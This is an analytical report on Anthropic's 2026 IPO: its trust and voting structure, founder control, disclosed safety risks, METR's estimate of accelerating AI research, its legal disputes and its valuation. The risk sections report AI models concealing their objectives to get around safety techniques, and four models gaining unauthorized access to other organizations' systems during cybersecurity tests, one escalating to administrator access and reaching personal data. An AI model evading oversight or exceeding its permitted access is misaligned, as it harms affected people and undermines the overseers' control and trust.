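Two of the lawyers who helped design the Trust were partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that later worked on the IPO. They and a Yale law professor explained the reasoning behind the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws and social norms did not yet restrain the companies building it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They wanted a structure that committed the company to its mission but still let investors make money.

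Becoming a public benefit corporation solved only part of this problem. Directors of such a company can consider more than profit, but ordinary shareholders still elect them and can replace them. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that all the main ways of holding directors accountable push them to favor shareholders' financial interests. It created the Trust to try to change who the directors answer to.

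The Trust has places for five trustees and had four when the final prospectus came out:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Shareholders have no part in the choice. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. In April 2026,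 for example, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board.

### How an election works

The board has seven seats. If all of them came up for election at once, three groups would take part:

1. The trustees would use their Class T share to fill three seats. Nobody else would vote on these.
2. The Trust would nominate a fourth director, but the board's nominating committee would have to consent.
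3. The founders' company and the Class A shareholders would vote on the other three seats. If four founders agreed on the candidates, those candidates would win.

The fourth seat makes the Trust's majority less secure than most summaries suggest. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the founders were expected to control the nominating committee, and that the Trust also needs the committee's consent to remove this director. The Trust can therefore replace three directors by itself, but not the fourth. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, the board could split three to three, leaving the fourth director with the deciding vote, and neither side could replace that director alone.

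OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a stronger formal position. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board.

Public shareholders can influence the last three seats only if the founders are divided. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want one candidate, three want another and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes go to the first candidate, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and that candidate wins. Outsiders are unlikely to gain influence this way, but the rule stops a quarrel among the founders from paralyzing the company.

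### Mergers and changes to the charter

If another company offered to buy Anthropic, the merger would first need the board's approval under Delaware law. The three directors the Trust chooses by itself could not block the deal if the other four supported it, so the seventh director might again have the deciding vote. Shareholders would then vote on the merger, which usually requires a majority of all the votes that could be cast. The founders could approve or block it on their own.

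Under these general rules, the Trust's Class T share has no vote on a merger. An acquirer would need approval from the board and the founders, but might not need it from the Trust or the public shareholders. A company's charter, which sets out its basic rules, can require additional approvals. Employees' Class E shares serve a similar purpose, since Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections.

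A change to the charter also needs approval from the board and a majority of the general vote. Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so the Trust would have to agree if the founders proposed an amendment that let it choose only two directors. This separate vote does not automatically apply when a merger changes the charter, so a company that wants it to apply then has to write that into the charter. Stokel-Walker reported that changing Anthropic's structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

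In late 2025, shareholders could still override the Trust, a power Anthropic called a "failsafe". This required the holders of either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* had earlier objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under terms the company had not published.

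Since the IPO, outside shareholders can't use a power of this kind on their own, because they can't reach even half of the general vote, let alone 85%. If they believed the Trust was ruining the company, they would have to persuade the founders first.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic's directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and its stated public benefit, but they don't have to give each the same weight. Delaware law gives them wide discretion. A director generally meets this duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision.

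The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Delaware does not require an outside body to check the report.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI Governance Survive the Public Markets* gives the minimum holding as 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is lower for a listed company. At $83 a share, 2% of Anthropic would have cost about $22 billion, and $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares. Listing therefore made it far easier to qualify, and smaller investors can combine their holdings to reach the minimum.

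A customer, or a member of the public harmed by Anthropic's technology, can't bring this kind of suit unless they own enough stock. The Trust probably can't either, because its single share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market value. Shareholders who do sue could complain that the directors cared too little about the public benefit or too little about profit, and most would probably complain about profit.

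Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The publicly traded examples Ortutay gives, the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, are all much smaller. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

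Since 2020, Delaware law has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary corporation with the same approvals that most other charter changes need, unless its charter requires more.

### Controlled-company status

Anthropic told investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq uses this term for a company in which one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for electing directors. Such a company does not have to follow three rules that normally apply:

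- Independent directors must make up a majority of the board.
- A committee of independent directors must oversee executives' pay.
- Independent directors must select or recommend candidates for the board.

Nasdaq still requires a controlled company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The company can also choose to follow the rules it is exempt from, so controlled status alone doesn't show that Anthropic's board lacks independence.

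The exemption for choosing candidates matters most because the nominating committee can veto the Trust's choice for the seventh seat. Nasdaq's rules would normally keep executives such as Dario and Daniela Amodei from controlling that decision. If the founders' control ended, Anthropic would have to meet those rules after a transition period, and the committee might then be more independent.

### How long the founders can stay in control

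The Class F share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. It has no expiry date. A majority of members decides how the share votes, so if only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

Lichtenberg wrote that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. For a founder with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the IPO price. If all seven founders did this, they would control Anthropic while owning about 0.25% of it.

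The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At $83 a share, that would be about $16 billion each, or $112 billion in total. They would keep roughly 2.5% of the company and the same 50.1% of the general vote. With an ordinary share structure, they would lose most of their voting power by giving away this much, so the Class F share removes one selfish reason not to honor the pledge. It also widens the gap between how much the founders control and how much they stand to lose if the company does badly.

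Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares have no ordinary votes, so the fund doesn't affect who controls the company.

Dario Amodei also holds proxies that let him vote Anthropic shares owned by charities, which keep the shares' financial value. These votes matter little while the founders agree and the Class F share exists. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, including those he casts with the charities' shares. If the Class F share disappeared, Class A shareholders alone would decide general matters, and his proxies would give him more influence.

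### Objections from investors and scholars

Large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years. They mainly object that public shareholders supply the money and bear the losses but can't remove managers who perform badly. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large US pension funds, wants companies that list with unequal voting rights to end those rights within seven years. The best person to run a company at its IPO may not be the best 15 years later. Anthropic's rule deals with founders leaving, but not with founders who stay too long. A time limit that shareholders could vote to extend would deal with both, though it would make the founders less certain that they could protect the mission in the long run.

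Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range, so other buyers more than made up for any who did. That price doesn't show that investors liked the structure, since they may have disliked it and still wanted a share of Anthropic's growth.

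Some critics worry that the Trust is too weak. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called leaving such large decisions to so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence.

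*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, explored "amoral drift", the idea that companies with a social mission gradually put profit first. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) list investors, business partners and employees who own stock among the sources of pressure to do so. Anthropic's Class E shares may therefore not protect its mission very well, because employees paid partly in shares have their own reasons to favor a higher share price.

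Amazon and Google have no general vote, but they can exert pressure through their contracts, which set conditions on when Anthropic can draw some of their financing. Zinner pointed out that having these rights doesn't show that suppliers have used them to influence the company.

Fried and Reiter are more concerned that trustees might do too much. They call people in this position "agents without principals", because nobody can dismiss them or easily measure whether they have benefited society. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they would not renew the brand's license in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year, Unilever gave the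 Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors had hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter say something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then lost most of its members after he returned. But two cases are weak evidence about how often such arrangements fail, and the reasons for Altman's dismissal remain disputed. Fried had also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. Anthropic's trustees choose directors instead of making business decisions themselves, so they have less direct power than the Ben & Jerry's directors did.

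The paper appeared in May 2026, before Anthropic adopted its listing structure. Fried and Reiter were somewhat reassured that a large majority of investors could dismiss Anthropic's trustees. The founders' 50.1% has since made that protection much less useful to outside investors.

### The case for founder control

The main defense is that shareholders who want quick profits could damage a company that invests years ahead. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and other uses that bring in no immediate revenue. A shareholder could raise short-term profits by forcing cuts in research, then sell before the company's models fell behind. Anthropic's founders can ignore such demands, though a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep employees.

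Founder control also protects Anthropic from an unwanted takeover. Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He argued that Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had considered him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to turn down a high offer. At Anthropic, the founders could also vote the deal down, so a bidder can't succeed just by offering public shareholders more money.

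Research by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida offers investors some reassurance. Technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks over their first three years, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But founders of especially promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so their companies might have done just as well without the extra votes. Three years is also too short to test the objection that founders may keep control long after they stop being the right people to have it.

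Anthropic told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true in 2026, but if public shareholders later conclude that it no longer is, the only practical thing they can do is sell their shares.

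## Safety and legal risks disclosed to investors

Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity and that an AI disaster might cost more than insurers could cover. Eight days before it priced the shares, it added that it had reached a safety threshold for AI-accelerated research. Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sue if the prospectus misled them, so the company had a financial reason to describe these dangers carefully.

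### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

A risk factor is a warning about something that could make an investment in the company lose value, and SEC rules require a prospectus to include the important ones. If a registration statement contains an important false statement, or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled, buyers of the shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can be liable too, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

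Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen. An investor who bought 100 shares at $83 and still held them at $50 could claim up to $3,300, less any part of the fall that the company could prove had another cause. If all 1.127 billion IPO shares were still held by their original buyers at that price, the claims would come to about $37 billion before any such reduction.

Investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they generally have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. The State of AI, an online publication, argued that Anthropic had until then been able to talk about existential risk with little consequence, and that the subject had even been a useful part of its brand.

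But the law also encourages companies to warn too much, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary warning does them little harm. Anthropic's warning about existential risk shows that the company thought the danger too serious to leave out, but not how likely it considers a disaster. An accident far less serious than human extinction could still frighten customers and governments enough to lower the share price.

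### Catastrophic harm and uninsurable losses

Risk factors fill 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some of that length comes from Anthropic's complicated financing and share structure.

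Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to detect it, because Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. As a result, its ability to measure their alignment, or how reliably they act as people intend, "may decline".

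Some of the disclosures concern past incidents. Mills reported that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

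Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, "may have sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company would then have to pay from its own assets. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so after a large enough disaster much of the cost would fall on the victims.

### Would Anthropic give up revenue for safety?

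Anthropic told investors that its success depends on developing the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability" to develop and test safety measures. It also warned that more safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It restricts access to some capabilities, but gave "no assurance" that it would correctly identify which ones to restrict.

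Much of the press called these warnings extraordinary, but Mowshowitz thought they were too mild. He wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that the company would not slow its development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry did too. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a few alarming sentences dominate a news story but take up little of a 93-page section.

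If Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic was willing to give up profit, the company took a legal risk as well as a reputational one. A shareholder who lost money because Anthropic withheld a profitable model might complain that the prospectus had understated the likelihood of such a decision.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a model could meet this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it without such a model if the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the baseline pace. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must then plausibly account for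 a substantial part of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic revised its disclosure twice in 15 days. On October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it acknowledged that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the first day of the roadshow, it told investors it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

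The November 2 change mattered legally because a federal appeals court has let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, and Facebook for describing a risk as only a possibility when it had allegedly already occurred. Anthropic's first version was open to the same objection.

The day before the November 10 filing, Anthropic published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model. Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing's statement, which concerned the direction of all the company's research rather than a single model.

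Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Zinner does not list a halt to training among these plans. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For shareholders, the immediate effect is more spending and reporting, and a greater chance of delays.

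### What METR found

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published its own findings on November 5. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

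METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main estimate used an index that combines many tests. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The policy requires only that automation cause a substantial part of a doubling, so the main uncertainty was whether the pace had doubled. Because the estimate was close to two and its range was wide, Anthropic had good reason to rely on expectations rather than claim that it had already observed a doubling.

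METR also examined whether Anthropic should have acted sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported in August that the acceleration was less than twofold. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

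Investors can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes the forecasts for future models that the November 10 statement is based on. Investors can sue over an opinion in a prospectus if the company didn't believe it or left out facts that seriously undermined it, but they would probably need the redacted forecasts to prove either.

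### Doubts among the staff

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and some of these had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some of Axios's sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make the model safe, and said that the company might slow down or hold back.

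The report doesn't establish how common these doubts are, since "many" could describe a small fraction of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that the risk from current models was low and that superintelligence worried him more.

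These doubts are also a commercial risk. If Anthropic can't release its best models, competitors may catch up with the ones it sells while it keeps paying for compute.

### The argument that listing weakens safety

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company to change course. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma asked whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Listed companies report results every quarter, so this situation could arise often.

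Anthropic's fixed costs make a pause harder to afford. Its compute contracts were due to cost about $8 billion every six weeks in the year to September 2027. The company can use much of that capacity to serve existing customers during a pause, but it needs new models to keep them.

Employees also have a large stake, which NPR estimated at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones. A 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $23 billion. Tallarita warned that founders and employees could together neutralize the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expected the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

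Most of these pressures existed before the IPO. Anthropic already had compute contracts, competitors and employees paid in shares. The listing added a daily share price and an easier way to sell. Selling could weaken the conflict of interest, because someone who is already rich from selling shares has less to lose by objecting to a risky release. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

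Some of Anthropic's harshest critics also object to its use of AI to build more powerful AI. That objection does not depend on the listing, since Anthropic did this as a private company and OpenAI does it without being listed. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

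### The argument that listing helps

On the day of the debut, chief executive Dario Amodei said the IPO had strengthened Anthropic's finances and its resolve to do the right thing. He promised to take as long as necessary over training and releases and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." His stake is worth more than $20 billion, so he is not a neutral judge, but the financial part of his argument is sound. With the money it raised in November, Anthropic could pay its bills until about late 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. A company with less cash would find it much harder to hold back a profitable model.

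The founders' voting control also helps, because outside shareholders can't replace the board over a delay. But it would protect a reckless decision equally well, so this argument depends on trusting the founders.

Listing also forces Anthropic to disclose more. The changes to the threshold paragraph would have been much less visible if the company had stayed private, and false statements in future reports could lead to lawsuits. Anthropic can still withhold technical evidence, as METR found.

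In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends building a leading AI company more broadly, arguing that a successful company with good safety practices pushes competitors to copy them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. More capital from a listing would strengthen both effects.

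### What has happened since November 19

More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. He wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, and said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical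 employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a broader pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Mowshowitz was surprised that Anthropic acted without waiting for its competitors. Amodei called the six-week pause substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI may develop, welcomed Amodei's essay but considered the measures far too small. He argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed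 out that moving researchers away from developing more capable models is also costly.

The shares rose 15.9% that day (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is the opposite of what Tallarita's argument implies, but it is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because some buyers may have been responding to rumors about Anthropic's technology. The rumors, which had spread over the weekend, were that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and buyers may have seen them as a sign that the technology was valuable. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet.

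The delay also had little effect on immediate sales, because a model that has not begun pretraining is months from release. By early December, Anthropic had yet to publish quarterly results as a listed company, so nobody could tell how it would treat a finished, profitable model after a bad quarter. Predictions that investors will weaken its safety commitments remain untested, as does Amodei's promise to resist pressure from them.

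### The dispute with the US government

In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to accept a condition allowing the government to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

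A judge temporarily blocked the measures in March. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By the time Anthropic filed its S-1, it had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

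Anthropic had already said the ban could cost it billions of dollars. In the S-1, it warned of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand additional contractual protections. These customers probably matter more to its finances than the Department of War does, because its revenue comes from many customers. Revenue grew rapidly throughout the dispute, so any harm to sales has been small compared with the growth in demand.

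In June, the government also imposed an export control that briefly limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control. It also reported that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The export control might have done more damage than the loss of federal contracts, because a lasting version could have cut Anthropic off from customers abroad while its minimum payments for compute stayed the same.

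### Copyright claims

Anthropic's largest copyright settlement came from a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that copyright law permitted training AI models on books as fair use, but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the judge preliminarily approved the settlement that month.

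Music publishers including Universal Music Group and Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In January 2026, they sued again for over $3 billion, accusing Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, or $3 billion for 20,000 songs, but courts often award much less than the maximum.

The authors' settlement and the publishers' $3 billion claim together equal about 3% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026. A ruling that training itself infringes copyright would be far more serious, because Anthropic might have to buy licenses for much of its training data or retrain its models without that data. The 2025 decision favored Anthropic on that point, but other courts don't have to follow it.

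## Valuation and trading after the debut

Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, 2026, 46% above the $83 IPO price. Nine days earlier they had closed below $83. Anthropic published no quarterly results between those dates, so the price rose because investors changed their view of the company's future or of AI stocks in general.

### Price compared with revenue

Investors often judge a young company's valuation by its revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by yearly revenue, because the company's profits are too small or erratic to be a useful guide.

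| Date | Valuation | Yearly revenue used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (Series G) | $380 billion | $14 billion run rate | 27.1 |
| May 2026 (Series H) | $965 billion | $47 billion run rate | 20.5 |
| November 18 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion, four times third-quarter revenue | 22.1 |
| November 18 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion run rate at the end of October | 18.5 |

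The February multiple was not unusual for the sector, since Longterm Wiki calculated about 25 for OpenAI at the time.

Based on run-rate revenue, the multiple fell at each step, even though the valuation almost quadrupled between February and November. The IPO multiple of 22.1 suggests that investors had become more optimistic since May only because it uses average revenue for the third quarter. Sales rose during the quarter, so that average is lower than the latest run rate.

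IPO buyers also got a share of the company's roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, including the money raised that month. Subtracting that amount from the company's valuation lowers the multiple from 22 to about 18.

In August, Fortune (2026) put Nvidia's valuation at more than $5 trillion, about 23 times its latest yearly revenue of $215.9 billion. Nvidia's net profit was 56% of revenue, while Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15% before tax. Investors paid about 42 times yearly profit for Nvidia and about 150 times annualized adjusted operating income for Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation makes sense only if the company grows much larger, much more profitable, or both.

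### Why the market value barely seemed to rise

MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gave Anthropic's market capitalization on December 3 as $1.58 trillion. That is only 5% more than the $1.5 trillion widely reported for the IPO, even though the share price had risen 46%, because the two figures are based on different share counts.

| Share price | About 13.1 billion existing shares | About 18.1 billion shares issued or promised |
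|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $121.04 | $1.58 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The larger count includes employees' stock options and the shares Amazon can get by converting its notes. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* pointed out the same ambiguity when Anthropic set its price range.

The larger count is better for judging the price, because Amazon will almost certainly convert its notes. It also fits the private rounds better. At $58.90 a share, May's $965 billion valuation implies 16.4 billion shares, more than existed even after the IPO. By the larger count, Anthropic was worth $2.2 trillion on December 3, or 27 times its October run rate, and the multiple had returned to its February level in two weeks.

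### What would justify the IPO price

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a valuation two days after Anthropic filed its S-1. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) gives his result as $1.48 trillion, very close to the IPO valuation, and lists his main assumptions:

- Revenue approaches $1 trillion a year by 2036.
- The operating margin reaches 27.5%.
- Each dollar of new investment supports $3 of additional yearly sales.
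- Investors require a return of 9.74% a year, the cost of capital.

In a simplified calculation, $1.48 trillion growing at 9.74% a year becomes $3.75 trillion in ten years. A 27.5% margin on $1 trillion of revenue is $275 billion, or about $206 billion after tax at an assumed 25% rate. To be worth $3.75 trillion, the company would have to be valued at about 18 times its after-tax profit, which is fairly normal for a large, established business.

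The growth is the difficult part, because Anthropic's revenue would have to rise about 31% a year for ten years from the third quarter's annualized $67.8 billion. Damodaran's best case is revenue of $1.5 trillion, or growth of about 36% a year, and his worst is $200 billion, or about 11% a year. If everything else stayed the same, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion in the best case and $300 billion in the worst.

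Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, also put the first-half operating loss at more than $8 billion, when it was $0.7 billion. He apparently subtracted only the revaluation of the convertible notes from the net loss, which left other financial charges in the figure. The error hardly affects a valuation that depends mostly on profits in the 2030s, but it made the business look weaker than it was. He also warned that spending on AI agents might fall in a recession, when Anthropic would still owe its compute payments, and rated the company's credit BB+, just below investment grade.

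The research firm New Constructs was far more skeptical, calling the IPO "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility" in early October, according to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026). It calculated that to justify the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 1,000% in 2026, 100% in 2027 and 56% a year from 2028 to 2035, with a 10% after-tax margin throughout. That growth would bring revenue to $3.6 trillion, about 1.4 times the current combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle.

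Chan Ahn estimated on the brokerage site Webull that $725 billion of revenue by 2036 would justify the same $2 trillion. He valued the company in 2036 at 25 times its free cash flow and assumed investors want a 10% return. If they want 13%, the revenue needed rises to about $950 billion.

| Estimate | Valuation | Revenue needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | About $1 trillion in 2036 | 27.5%, operating |
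| Ahn | $2 trillion | $725 billion in 2036 | 25%, free cash flow |
| New Constructs, high case | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | 10%, after tax |
| New Constructs, low case | $144 billion | About $445 billion in 2035 | 20%, after tax |

New Constructs' scenario for a $2 trillion valuation requires five times as much revenue as Ahn's. Half of this gap comes from the profit margin, because a company that keeps 10 cents per dollar of sales needs two and a half times the sales of one that keeps 25 to earn the same profit. The rest comes from how each analyst values future profits and the investment needed to earn them. New Constructs' $3.6 trillion revenue requirement is especially discouraging, and Anthropic could reach the same valuation with far lower sales if its margins were higher.

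New Constructs' low case is harder to accept. In it, Anthropic earns an after-tax operating profit of $89 billion in 2035, the same as Meta's over the past year. Investors valued Meta at $1.63 trillion in early December. Discounted at 10% a year, a company worth that much in nine years would be worth about $690 billion today, almost five times New Constructs' figure. The firm may have assumed that Anthropic will have to invest enormous sums before then. That is possible for a company with $900.9 billion of commitments, but compute rent is mostly an operating cost, and also subtracting it as investment would count it twice.

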